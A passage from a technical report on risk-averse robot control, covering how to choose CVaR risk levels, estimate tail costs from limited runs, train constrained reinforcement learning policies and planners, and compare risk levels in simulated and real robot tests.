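It is sensible to use costs to express how bad each harm is, and the risk level $\alpha$ to account for costs accumulating within a run and for doubts about the model. A designer who raises the cost of injury out of caution and then lowers $\alpha$ for the same reason counts that concern twice.

### Who is entitled to choose

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two roles for a machine that acts on someone's behalf: a representative, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, and a tool, whose attitude its developers should set or narrowly limit. Thoma (2022) shows in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this choice matters even when everyone agrees on how bad each outcome is.

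In Thoma's example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane, even after reflection, to rule out killing two people. A controller that minimises the CVaR of deaths would stay in lane only at levels below 0.002, so at a level of 0.05 or 0.01 it would change lanes.

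A designer decides for many cars at once. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%. Thoma concludes that a machine acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each decision, while one acting for its user may have to be risk-averse. A regulator who applied CVaR at 0.1 to the total number of deaths would also choose to change lanes, because the CVaR is about 235 deaths for changing and 330 for staying. Much of the disagreement between user and regulator therefore arises because they apply the risk level over different periods.

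Public opinion may not settle the choice of risk level. In the abstract of her Global Priorities Institute seminar, Thoma observes that people tend to treat small and large stakes inconsistently. This inconsistency is irrational under expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine which of the two attitudes they should change.

The case for risk neutrality also depends on the 100,000 cases being independent. An error that every car shares, such as software underestimating the speed of approaching cars, doesn't average out, as with the unknown floor friction. A regulator can reasonably be risk-neutral about independent accidents and still demand a strict risk level for errors shared by a whole fleet.

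The person at risk is often neither the user nor the regulator. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) points out that people who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system can be wronged when the decision-maker neglects their responsibilities. A passenger who picks a bolder setting arrives sooner, while pedestrians bear part of the extra danger without having a say. Thoma notes that expected totals don't reflect how risk is distributed, so a policy could reduce deaths overall while concentrating them among pedestrians.

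These considerations favour having a public body that answers to bystanders set the tolerable frequency of harm to them, and letting users decide how much risk to take with their own property. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* recommends something similar for high-stakes uses of language models, where users could choose a risk level only within a validated interval and the operator would log their choices. For a vehicle, the interval needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a car that brakes at every slight uncertainty endangers the drivers behind it.

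## Training a controller at the chosen level

After choosing a risk level and a cost limit, a designer needs a policy that meets them. The designer can train one by trial and error or have a planner choose actions as the robot moves. Both approaches require estimating the tail of the cost distribution, which gets harder as $\alpha$ falls because fewer runs fall in the tail.

### How many runs the tail needs

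The simplest estimate of CVaR sorts $N$ runs by cost and averages the worst $\alpha N$. With 1,000 runs, that leaves 100 in the tail at $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten at $\alpha = 0.01$. Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, give actuaries a formula for the resulting error when $N$ is large. If $s^2$ is the variance of the costs within the tail, the variance of the estimate is about

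$$\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha N}.$$

The formula follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR, which is minimised when the threshold $z$ equals VaR. A small error in $z$ near this minimum barely changes the CVaR estimate, so nearly all the error comes from the average excess over the threshold. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) states the result in terms of the variance of that excess. The excess is zero in a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs. In the rest it has mean $m = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ and variance $s^2$, so its overall variance is $\alpha s^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)m^2$. Averaging over $N$ runs divides this variance by $N$, and dividing the average by $\alpha$ divides it by $\alpha^2$, which gives the formula.

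The table applies it to 1,000 runs from two cost distributions, both with a mean of 10.

| $\alpha$ | Runs in the tail | CVaR, exponential | Standard error | CVaR, Pareto with $a = 3$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 16.9 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 33.0 | 1.4 | 21.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 56.1 | 4.5 | 46.4 | 9.8 |

For the Pareto cost, a standard error of 5% takes about 130 runs at $\alpha = 1$ and about 17,700 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The formula fails for even heavier tails. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) notes that the large-sample result requires a finite variance, which a Pareto cost has only if $a$ is above 2. If $a$ is between 1 and 2, CVaR exists but the formula gives no usable error. Manistre (2008), in *Summary of ERM paper*, warns that no set of error formulas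 works in all circumstances. A designer can check the error directly by repeating the whole estimate on several independent batches of runs.

The estimate also tends to be too low, because it uses the threshold that gives the smallest result for the sampled runs, and on average that result is below the true minimum. The bias is worst when the tail contains less than one run. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the estimate from 1,000 runs is the worst cost among them. For the exponential distribution, this averages about 75, while the true CVaR is 102.

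Training makes these problems worse because the policy changes after every batch, so each estimate has to come from a single batch. With batches of 100 runs and $\alpha = 0.01$, 37% of batches contain no run from the worst 1%.

### One failure in a million

Requirements for serious harm are often far stricter than any level in the table. Suppose a designer wants to show that a robot has a serious collision in fewer than one mission in a million. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, $N$ missions would all pass without a collision with probability $(1-10^{-6})^N$. For 95% confidence this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

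$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}.$$

Three million missions of 0.1 hours each take 300,000 hours of operation, or 34 years for one robot and about four months for a hundred. A single collision raises the requirement to about 4.7 million missions. A robot that is only slightly better than the limit will probably fail the test. Even at half the permitted collision rate, a robot has only a 22% chance of completing three million missions without a collision, and at a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. If engineers retrain the policy, they can't simply add the old missions to the new ones, because they are testing a different controller.

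Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulator runs needed, and Manistre and Hancock explore it as a way to improve tail estimates from a given sample. The simulator makes dangerous events more common than in reality, and each run is weighted by its true probability divided by its simulated one. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one mission in 10,000, and that the robot hits the pedestrian in 1% of those missions. If the simulator makes someone step out in half of all runs, 10,000 runs contain about 50 collisions, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimated rate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 10{,}000$, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce as many collisions. To estimate CVaR, the designer sorts the runs by cost and takes the weighted average of the worst ones, which together make up a share $\alpha$ of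 the total weight.

This reduction in runs depends on knowing how often pedestrians step out. If the true figure is three in 10,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of three, regardless of the number of runs. Importance sampling also does little to detect dangers that the designer didn't think to make more common. A brake fault that causes one more collision per million missions would double the true rate, but the 5,000 runs without a pedestrian would have only a 0.5% chance of revealing it. If they missed it, the estimate would stay near one in a million, and its small standard error would not reflect the missing fault. Three million real missions avoid both problems, as long as they resemble future missions.

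Training should use the same weights. Without them, the policy learns as if someone steps out in every other mission, and it will be more cautious than the stated risk level requires.

### Three updates from one batch of runs

A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters slightly after every batch of runs, so that actions from good runs become more likely and actions from bad runs less likely. Chow and colleagues extend this approach to a CVaR constraint. They introduce a multiplier $\lambda$, which is the price of exceeding the limit, and look for a balance point of

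$$-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\left(z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\,0)\big] - d\right).$$

The policy and the threshold $z$ change so as to make this expression smaller, and $\lambda$ changes so as to make it larger. Each batch of $N$ runs leads to three updates:

1. The threshold $z$ rises if more than a share $\alpha$ of the runs cost at least $z$, and falls if fewer do. It therefore settles at the VaR of the current policy.
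2. Each run receives a score, $R - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(C-z,\,0)$, and the policy changes in the direction that makes high-scoring runs more likely.
3. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the estimated CVaR is above $d$ and falls if it is below, but stays between zero and a maximum.

Of the ten runs, eight cost 0, one costs 4 and one costs 16. Suppose the tail share is $\alpha = 0.2$, the cost limit is $d = 5$, the penalty weight is $\lambda = 1$ and the threshold is $z = 10$. Only one run in ten reaches the threshold, half the intended share, so $z$ falls. The run that cost 16 loses $6/0.2 = 30$ points from its score, while the run that cost 4 loses nothing, although it belongs to the tail. The CVaR estimate is $10 + 0.6/0.2 = 13$, which is 8 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. When $z$ reaches 4, the costliest run loses 60 points if $\lambda$ is still 1, and the CVaR estimate is the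 correct 10. A misplaced threshold overstates the CVaR, and in this example it also halves the penalty on the costliest run.

The threshold moves fastest, so that it can keep up with the current policy. The policy moves more slowly and the multiplier $\lambda$ slowest of all, so that the policy has time to adapt before $\lambda$ changes much. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy if the step sizes shrink at suitably different rates. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, runs of bounded length and at least one policy that stays strictly within the limit. If $\lambda$ settles at its maximum, the algorithm doubles the maximum and continues.

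They also give a version that updates during a run. It adds one number to the state, a remaining budget that starts at $z$ and shrinks with each cost. A run that ends over budget incurs a final penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ times the overspend. This turns the tail constraint into an ordinary cost on the last step, so a standard critic (a learned estimate of future cost) can predict it from any point in the run. Including the budget in the state also gives the policy information about past costs, which the best policy for static risk generally needs.

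A low risk level causes the most trouble for the second update, because only runs above the threshold are penalized and their penalty is multiplied by $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and 100 runs per batch, a typical update depends on a single penalized run, weighted a hundredfold, and the next batch may contain none. The convergence proof still holds, but it doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

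### Making the updates stable

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, found the plain policy update fragile when they trained four-legged robots to walk. They require the CVaR of the return to stay above a floor, rather than constraining a separate cost. Their version starts from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that compares each action with what the policy usually achieves from the same situation. This comparison is less noisy than judging an action by the outcome of the whole run.

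PPO also clips its updates, so changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction brings no additional gain. Zeng and Dixit add a clip to the tail penalty so that a few extreme runs can't dominate an update when $\alpha$ is small. As printed, however, their formula caps the penalty only when an update makes a bad run's actions more likely. The penalty acts to make those actions less likely, and the formula doesn't limit changes in that direction.

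They also shorten the runs. They simulate 2,048 robots in parallel, and waiting for each to finish would waste most of the computing time, so they stop every run after a fixed number of steps and add the critic's estimate of the remaining return. Because that estimate is an average, the method is risk-averse about what happens before the cut-off but close to risk-neutral about what happens after it. For example, if every robot has a 5% chance of falling after the cut-off, each return is lower by 5% of the penalty for a fall, and the falls don't appear as very low returns in the tail of the distribution.

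In ten training runs at $\alpha = 0.25$, the new method learned more slowly than risk-neutral PPO at first but reached a similar return by the end. The earlier method of Ying and colleagues was unstable and slower to converge. It lacks both the second clip and the truncated returns, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two changes helped. The whole training took about 15 minutes on one workstation.

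Zeng and Dixit set the floor on CVaR to a moving average of the policy's own VaR, weighted 30% to the current batch and 70% to the previous floor. For returns, VaR is never below CVaR, so once training levels off, the floor generally lies above the CVaR it is supposed to bound. The multiplier then keeps rising until it reaches its fixed maximum, after which the method maximises the mean return plus a constant multiple of CVaR. This pushes the policy to improve its bad runs but doesn't guarantee any particular result for them. To enforce a safety limit taken from a requirement, a designer would have to replace the moving floor with a fixed one.

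### Critics that predict a distribution

A distributional critic avoids the shortage of tail runs by learning from every step of every run. In the method of Yang and colleagues, one neural network predicts the mean future cost $Q$ of each action in each state, and another predicts its variance $V$. Both learn from single steps, because the variance at one step follows from the predictions for the next. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, their equation simplifies to

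$$V(s,a) = \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a')\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

Future cost is uncertain because the next situation is uncertain and the possible next situations differ in expected cost. The method puts the predicted mean $Q$ and variance $V$ of future cost into the bell-curve formula for CVaR, $Q + k\sqrt{V}$, and uses the result to adjust a multiplier. Lowering $\alpha$ only changes $k$, so a level of 0.01 needs no more runs than a level of 0.5.

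Calculating CVaR from the mean and standard deviation alone relies on costs following a bell curve. Yang and colleagues ran a risk-neutral method with a cost limit of 15 on a navigation task and tested the final policies in 300 runs. The mean cost was 14.3, and the worst tenth of runs averaged 141.8, so nearly all the cost came from that tenth. If those runs had all cost about the same, the standard deviation would have been about 43. The bell-curve formula would then put CVaR at 90 for $\alpha = 0.1$, where the measured value was 141.8, and at 48 for $\alpha = 0.5$, where it was 28.6.

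Even so, the policies that Yang and colleagues trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ kept the average of the worst tenth at 14.3, just within the limit. One possible reason is that the method applies the limit in every situation the robot reaches, not just at the start, which adds caution that the formula lacks.

Discounting is another source of error. The critic predicts discounted cost, so Yang and colleagues have to convert the limit on total cost into a discounted one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and harm spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a total of 15 corresponds to a discounted total of about 1.5. But rare harm tends to come in bursts, and a burst of 15 at step 500 adds only about 0.1 to the discounted total measured from the first step.

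Quantile critics do not assume that costs follow a bell curve. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a later form of Yang and colleagues' method that uses a network to take a share $k$ as input and return the cost that a share $k$ of outcomes does not exceed. CVaR is the average of these costs for $k$ between $1-\alpha$ and 1. During training with $k = 0.9$, an outcome above the prediction pushes it up nine times as strongly as an outcome below pushes it down, so the prediction settles where one outcome in ten lies above it.

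This lets the critic represent a distribution with many zeros and a few large costs. But only one outcome in a hundred lies above the 0.99 quantile, so the network still has little data for learning that quantile. Some critics instead store a fixed set of quantiles, which may include none in the far tail. If 32 quantiles sit at the midpoints of equal probability intervals, two lie in the worst 5% and none in the worst 1%.

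There is no general proof that training a risk-averse controller converges. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, point out that the known guarantees cover evaluating a fixed policy or maximising the mean outcome, not choosing actions by the tail of the outcome distribution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on complex tasks, the quantile method can fail to find a policy within the risk limit. For those tasks it uses a linear approximation of the risk instead. In a simple maze, however, the linear version never found the solution, so the maze experiments used the quantile method.

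Moghimi and Ku use a quantile critic to speed up their fixed-threshold method for static risk. After training a policy for one threshold, their algorithm takes the next threshold from the critic's predicted distribution at the starting state and trains again. This replaces the outer search over thresholds with a single lookup. They prove that the objective improves with each round.

### Sampled futures in a planner

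A planner needs no training if it has a model of what may happen next. It samples $N$ possible futures, such as paths that nearby pedestrians might take, and looks for a plan $u$ whose costs $C_1(u), \dots, C_N(u)$ satisfy the CVaR limit. With Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the limit becomes a set of simple inequalities:

$$z + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \le d, \qquad e_i \ge C_i(u) - z, \qquad e_i \ge 0 .$$

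Each $e_i$ is at least the amount by which the cost of future $i$ exceeds the threshold. The optimiser chooses the plan, the threshold and the $e_i$ together. If any threshold satisfies the inequalities, the sampled CVaR is within the limit. With 200 futures, the constraint adds 201 variables and 401 inequalities. If every cost is a convex function of the plan, the constraint is convex too. Obstacles usually prevent this, since a robot can pass on the left or the right but not through the middle. A safety filter can use the same inequalities while minimising the change to the proposed action.

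*RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) avoids the optimisation problem by choosing from a finite list of velocity commands. Its planner keeps several simple models of how a nearby obstacle might behave, for example standing still, keeping its speed, yielding or moving aggressively. It gives more weight to models that predicted the latest observations well and samples futures from the weighted mixture. For each command, it simulates the robot in every sampled future and records the robot's progress and peak danger. The command's score is the average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of the peak danger. The best-scoring command passes through a safety filter, which can replace it if the robot would come too close to something.

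Han and Zhu reject scoring each command by its single worst future, which looks more cautious, because one freak sample can then decide the outcome and make the robot brake or take long detours even though nearly all futures are safe. Suppose there are 50 futures. Command A has a danger of 1 in 49 of them and 10 in the other. Command B has a danger of 6 in five futures and 1 in the rest. If the robot compares only the worst futures, it chooses B, because B's highest danger is 6 and A's is 10. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ averages the worst five futures, which gives 2.8 for A and 6 for B, so the robot chooses A.

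The worst sample also doesn't estimate any fixed property of the command. For an exponential danger with a mean of 10, the worst of 50 samples averages 45 and the worst of 500 averages 68. Using a faster computer to draw more samples would therefore make the robot more cautious, whereas it would only make a CVaR estimate more accurate. CVaR has this advantage only if $\alpha N$ is well above 1, since otherwise the tail contains little more than the single worst sample.

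Han and Zhu also bound the sampling error. For $M$ commands and a danger between 0 and $B$, all the CVaR estimates are within

$$\frac{B}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 50 commands, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, an error of at most a tenth of $B$ requires about 38,000 futures, and halving $\alpha$ quadruples the number. Typical errors are much smaller than this bound, which has to hold for every possible distribution. Even so, it concerns only the planner's own model of the obstacles and doesn't cover errors in that model.

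Computing time limits $N$ in practice. The full planner took 536 milliseconds per decision in simulation, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels about half a metre. Averaging the tail adds almost no time. When the planner did not update model weights, it took 429 milliseconds with CVaR and 428 with the mean. Nearly all the time goes into simulating futures, and a lower level requires more of these simulations.

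The tail score contributed less to safety than the filter did. In 60 simulated runs through bottlenecks with moving obstacles, the full planner had no collisions, and a version that scored by mean danger had one. With the tail score but no filter, the robot collided in 28 runs and reached the goal in only 11. Han and Zhu argue against planners that use the worst sample, but their comparison doesn't include one.

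### When successful runs teach nothing

Some failures of risk-averse training have little to do with estimation error. Greenberg and colleagues pointed out one in 2022 that affects methods which maximise the CVaR of the return directly. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in 5 runs out of 100, for a return of 10, and gets 0 in the others. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst ten runs all have a return of 0. The five successes lie outside this tail, so they don't affect training. The CVaR stays at 0 until the robot succeeds in more than 90% of runs.

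Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets successful runs contribute to training. For a fixed threshold $z$, maximising CVaR is the same as maximising the average capped return, $\min(R, z)$, because the shortfall below $z$ is $z$ minus the capped return. With a cap of 5, each success in the example counts as 5 and each failure as 0, so every additional success raises the average. The cap has to be above the policy's current VaR, which is 0 here, or all runs would again have the same capped return.

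Zeng and Dixit describe the method as faster and more stable than learning a whole distribution, but in their comparison it learned less from successes than their constrained method. The method caps returns, so an excellent run counts no more than one that just reaches the cap. In a constrained problem, the mean return remains the objective and every run contributes to it in full, which is another reason to put the risk level in the constraint.

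### Routes the robot never tries

A constrained method can still get stuck if it avoids an option before learning its cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this in a maze with two routes. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, while the long route always has a cost of 4. The CVaR limit is 5 at a risk level of 0.05. With a guard in 15% of runs, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7 but a CVaR of 20, so only the long route is acceptable.

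The risk-neutral method took the short route every time. The quantile version of Yang and colleagues' method found the long route in six of ten training runs, and in three when the guard appeared in only 10% of runs. In the other cases the robot took neither route, probably because the critic overestimated the cost of the long route early on and the policy then stopped collecting the experience that would have corrected the error.

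The proposed remedy explores with one policy and trains another. Several critics estimate reward and cost, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the estimates for an action are. The exploring policy favours actions that look good when reward is taken from towards the high end of the estimates and cost from towards the low end, but it stays within a set distance of the trained policy. The trained policy learns from the resulting experience in the usual way. This method found the long route in all ten training runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the rarer one.

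With the more frequent guard, the optimistic method also needed fewer training steps on average than the older one, 230,000 against 308,000. But these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps, and the older method's six successful runs took only about 180,000 each, so the benefit of optimism in that setting is fewer failures rather than faster learning. The experimenters also helped both methods by placing a small reward on the way to the long route, after robots kept stopping short of it.

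Keramati and colleagues had earlier applied optimism to the return distribution itself. For an action tried $n$ times, their method moves a share $c/\sqrt{n}$ of the probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible return. With $c = 0.5$, this removes the worst tenth of the outcomes of an action tried 25 times. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot therefore starts to take an action's worst tenth into account only after 25 attempts. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it starts to take the worst hundredth into account only after 2,500. The method found good policies substantially faster than simpler exploration did in simulated machine maintenance and medical treatment.

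With this kind of optimism, a controller deliberately tries dangerous actions. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, and the maze experiments don't guarantee safety during training either. Dangerous actions don't matter in a simulator, but on a physical robot it is safer to treat unfamiliar actions as risky, as Stachowicz and Levine did with their off-road car, and to accept that the robot may miss a better route.

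### Multipliers that swing or hit their cap

The multiplier depends on an estimate of CVaR, which is noisy when the level is low. With 100 runs per batch and an exponential cost averaging 10, the estimate has a standard error of 4.4 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 14 at $\alpha = 0.01$. A batch with several bad runs drives the multiplier up, and the policy becomes more cautious. The estimated CVaR then falls below the limit, the multiplier drops, and the policy takes more risk again. Engineers who stop training at an arbitrary point may therefore get a policy that is too cautious or too risky.

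Larger batches and a slower multiplier dampen the swings but lengthen training. A distributional critic provides a steadier signal because it draws on earlier experience, but an error in the critic then affects every update in the same direction. Capping the multiplier prevents extreme values but can hide a failure, because the penalty for harm stops rising at a fixed cap while the policy may still be over the limit. Chow and colleagues' rule of doubling the cap avoids this problem if some policy can meet the limit. If none can, the multiplier keeps growing. To check whether the limit can be met, the designer can train a policy to minimise the CVaR of cost, with no task reward, and measure on fresh runs how low it gets.

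## Comparing risk levels on robots

Training can make a policy more or less cautious than its risk level implies, and the real robot will meet disturbances that were not in the simulator. The designer can find out how much this matters by training policies at several risk levels and comparing them on the same test runs.

### A test procedure

Five levels are enough to start with: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. They protect against outcomes being up to 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20 times as likely as the model predicts, so the steps between them are of similar size. The cost function, cost limit, control rate and run length should be the same at every level. If the limit changed along with the level, it would be unclear which had changed the behaviour. For rare harm, the two changes could even cancel out, because the constraint then depends only on the product of the level and the limit.

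Training is random, so engineers repeat it with several random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of events in the simulator. Suppose the true mean cost of policies trained at one level varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3. The average over three seeds then has a standard error of about 1.7, however many test runs each policy gets. Five seeds with 400 test runs each are reasonable in a simulator, since 100 of the 2,000 runs then fall in the tail at a level of 0.05. All policies should face the same starting positions and disturbances, so that none has an easier test.

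For each training level, the tester should report:

- the return, the completion rate and the time that completed runs took
- the mean cost
- the CVaR of the cost at all five levels
- the share of runs over the limit
- the number of seeds and runs, and how much the results varied between seeds

If each policy's CVaR is reported only at the risk level it was trained for, the figures aren't comparable across policies trained at different levels. The same runs can be used to compute each policy's CVaR at every level, after sorting them once by cost.

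The results at level 1 also help check the software, because a risk-averse method should behave like its risk-neutral counterpart at that level. If it doesn't, something other than the level is affecting the comparison. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tests a planner at six levels from 0.01 to 1, with 300 runs each, on two simulated tasks in which the controller can't observe its situation directly. At level 1, its tail-cost score on one task was 109.9, against 107.3 for the ordinary risk-neutral planner, a difference within the error. The risk-averse planner's advantage grew as the level fell.

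The tester then repeats the comparison with disturbances that were absent from training, such as delayed commands, slippery floors or faulty sensor readings. Finally, the tester should check the chosen level on a set of fresh runs. The best of five noisy results is likely to be partly due to luck, so the runs used to select a policy make it look better than it is.

### Signs that a level is too low or too high

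A level may be too low if:

- the robot stands still or runs out of time although a safe route exists
- it doesn't carry out commands to move
- the planner or safety filter often finds no permitted action
- completion falls from one level to the next, but the tail cost doesn't

A level may be too high if:

- the mean cost is within the limit, but a few runs exceed the limit many times over
- a small share of runs accounts for most of the total cost
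- the completion rate drops sharply once runs with a collision count as failures

*PA-SaR* (2026) compares three planners for search-and-rescue robots over 500 matched runs. The ordinary planner completed 97.2% of its runs, but only 50.2% without a collision. A planner that kept a fixed safety margin around its path never hit terrain or victims, but it completed only 34.4% of runs without a collision when contact with fire is counted. A third planner, which adapted the margin to the conditions, completed 81.2% without a collision. None of the three uses CVaR, but the results show the same two errors, too little caution and too much.

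Fire was a problem for the cautious planners too, and *PA-SaR* suggests a possible reason but does not verify it. When the robot's own cell starts to burn, the planner may reject an escape because a disturbance could push the robot back into the flames. If it rejects every escape, the robot stays in the fire. Testers should therefore record what happens to a robot after its planner runs out of permitted actions.

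Slow or hesitant behaviour is also poor evidence of a smaller tail of high costs. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) compares three policies for an underwater robot whose movement costs more when it carries more. The policy based on a cautious rule of thumb had a much higher mean cost than the risk-neutral policy, and its costs above the mean were spread at least as widely. The risk-averse policy made a few extra stops to unload, which shortened its trips with a full load, the source of the largest costs.

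Poor results at a strict level can also come from failed training, which the table of CVaRs helps to detect. Suppose the policy trained at 0.05 has a CVaR of 30 at that level, while the policy trained at 0.25 has a CVaR of 22 at 0.05. The second policy's lower CVaR shows that training at 0.05 missed a better policy. Raising the level may still be the easiest remedy, but the designer shouldn't conclude that the stricter requirement is impossible to meet.

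In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for a simulated robot with a wheeled base and an arm. The policy takes the risk level as an input, and its performance collapsed at levels below 0.05. They attribute this to noisy estimates from using such a small part of the predicted distribution. Their critic predicts 200 quantiles, and a level of 0.01 uses only two of them. The policy also had little practice at such low levels, because training drew levels evenly between 0.01 and 1, so only about 4% were below 0.05.

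### A navigation task with hazards

Yang and colleagues provide an early reference result for comparing risk levels. A simulated robot has to reach a goal on a flat map with a hazardous area, and every step inside the hazard adds 1 to the cost. Each step also reduces the reward by 0.2, which encourages the robot to hurry. Every constrained method had a cost limit of 15. They trained each method with three seeds and ran each resulting policy 100 times, for 300 test runs per method.

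| Training | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on mean cost | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on CVaR at 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on CVaR at 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on CVaR at 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The paths match the figures. Without a constraint, the robot takes the shortest route, straight through the hazard. With a limit on the mean, or on CVaR at 0.9, it still cuts through part of the hazard when this saves time. With CVaR at 0.5 it takes fewer risks, and at 0.1 it keeps well away from the hazard. The extra distance is small: if the policies trained at 0.9 and 0.1 both reach the goal, the difference of 0.99 in return corresponds to about five steps, in runs of up to 1,000 steps.

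Limiting the mean cost lowered it from 21.7 to 14.3, but the cost in the worst tenth of runs rose to two and a half times its level with no constraint. In those runs the robot spent an average of about 142 steps in the hazard, much longer than it needs to drive through. Yang and colleagues observed robots getting stuck in the hazard early in training, and the final policy may still get stuck occasionally.

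A more puzzling result is that the policy trained at a level of 0.9 had less than a third of the mean cost of the risk-neutral policy and also a higher return. The two constraints should be nearly the same, since under the bell-curve formula a level of 0.9 adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean. The 0.9 policy's CVaR at its own level was 4.6, far below the limit of 15, so it could have taken more risk for more reward.

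The risk level alone can't explain this caution. The method also applies the limit in every situation the robot reaches, and its critic may overestimate the variance of future cost. The extra network that predicts the variance may affect training, and with three seeds, some of the difference may be due to chance. Running the same method at a risk level of 1 would have helped tell these causes apart, but Yang and colleagues compare it with a separate risk-neutral method.

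Yang and colleagues found that a similar share of runs exceeded the limit under the risk-neutral constraint and the risk level of 0.9, but the cost of the worst tenth of runs was 141.8 under the risk-neutral constraint and 31.4 at 0.9. The share of runs over the limit would not have shown this improvement.

The safety gain from lowering the risk level from 0.5 to 0.1 is less certain than it looks in the table. For each policy, nearly all the cost came from the worst 30 of the 300 runs. Even if those 30 runs had all had the same cost, chance variation in how many such runs occurred would give the CVaR at 0.1 a standard error of about 17%, or 3.1 for the first policy and 2.5 for the second. The measured difference in CVaR between the policies is 3.6, which is smaller than its standard error of about 4. The lower risk level may therefore have improved safety very little, while return fell from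 0.19 to −0.43.

### When caution helps the robot arrive

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* describes a task where a collision ends the run, whereas the robot in the hazard task could drive through danger and still reach its goal. A simulated wheeled robot crosses an arena 10 metres square with eight round obstacles, four of them in random places. The method constrains CVaR and is tested at three risk levels, which this report converts to the share of worst outcomes.

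| Level | Reached the goal | Collided | States that passed the sensor check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 12.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99.1% |

Here the strictest risk level was best for both safety and task completion, because a robot that avoids collisions is also more likely to reach its goal. Whether caution lowers performance depends on whether harm stops the task, so a trade-off curve measured on one task may slope the opposite way on another.

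The last column comes from a different kind of test. For each state the robot visited, the experimenters calculated which actions the network could choose if its inputs were off by up to 0.01. They took nine actions from that range and checked whether any would lead to a collision before the next decision. The overall figure was lower at 0.5 than at 0.9, although the paper describes the safety results as improving consistently towards the strict level. The check covers one control interval at a time, so it doesn't prove that a whole run is safe.

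The methods rank differently by mean cost than by collision rate. A method that constrained the expected cost had a mean cost of 1.17 and collided in 4% of runs, while the CVaR method at 0.1 had a mean cost of 1.52 and collided in 1.7%. Such reversals can easily occur because each step closer than half a metre to an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and a collision also adds 1 but ends the run, which prevents further cost. A robot that spends two steps that close to an obstacle therefore has a higher cost than one that crashes on its first such step. Before comparing risk levels, a designer should check that the cost function ranks such runs correctly.

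The experimenters then ran the policy trained at a risk level of 0.1 on a real Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, in 500 trials. The robot reached the goal in 90% of them and collided in 8%. If the trials were independent, the true collision rate is probably between 6% and 11%. The collision rate in simulation was 1.7%, but it came from only ten pairs of start and goal for each of five seeds, so chance may account for part of the difference. The real trials help judge whether this policy is safe enough, but they can't show that 0.1 is a better level than 0.5, because the experimenters tested no other level on the real robot.

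### A four-legged robot on difficult ground

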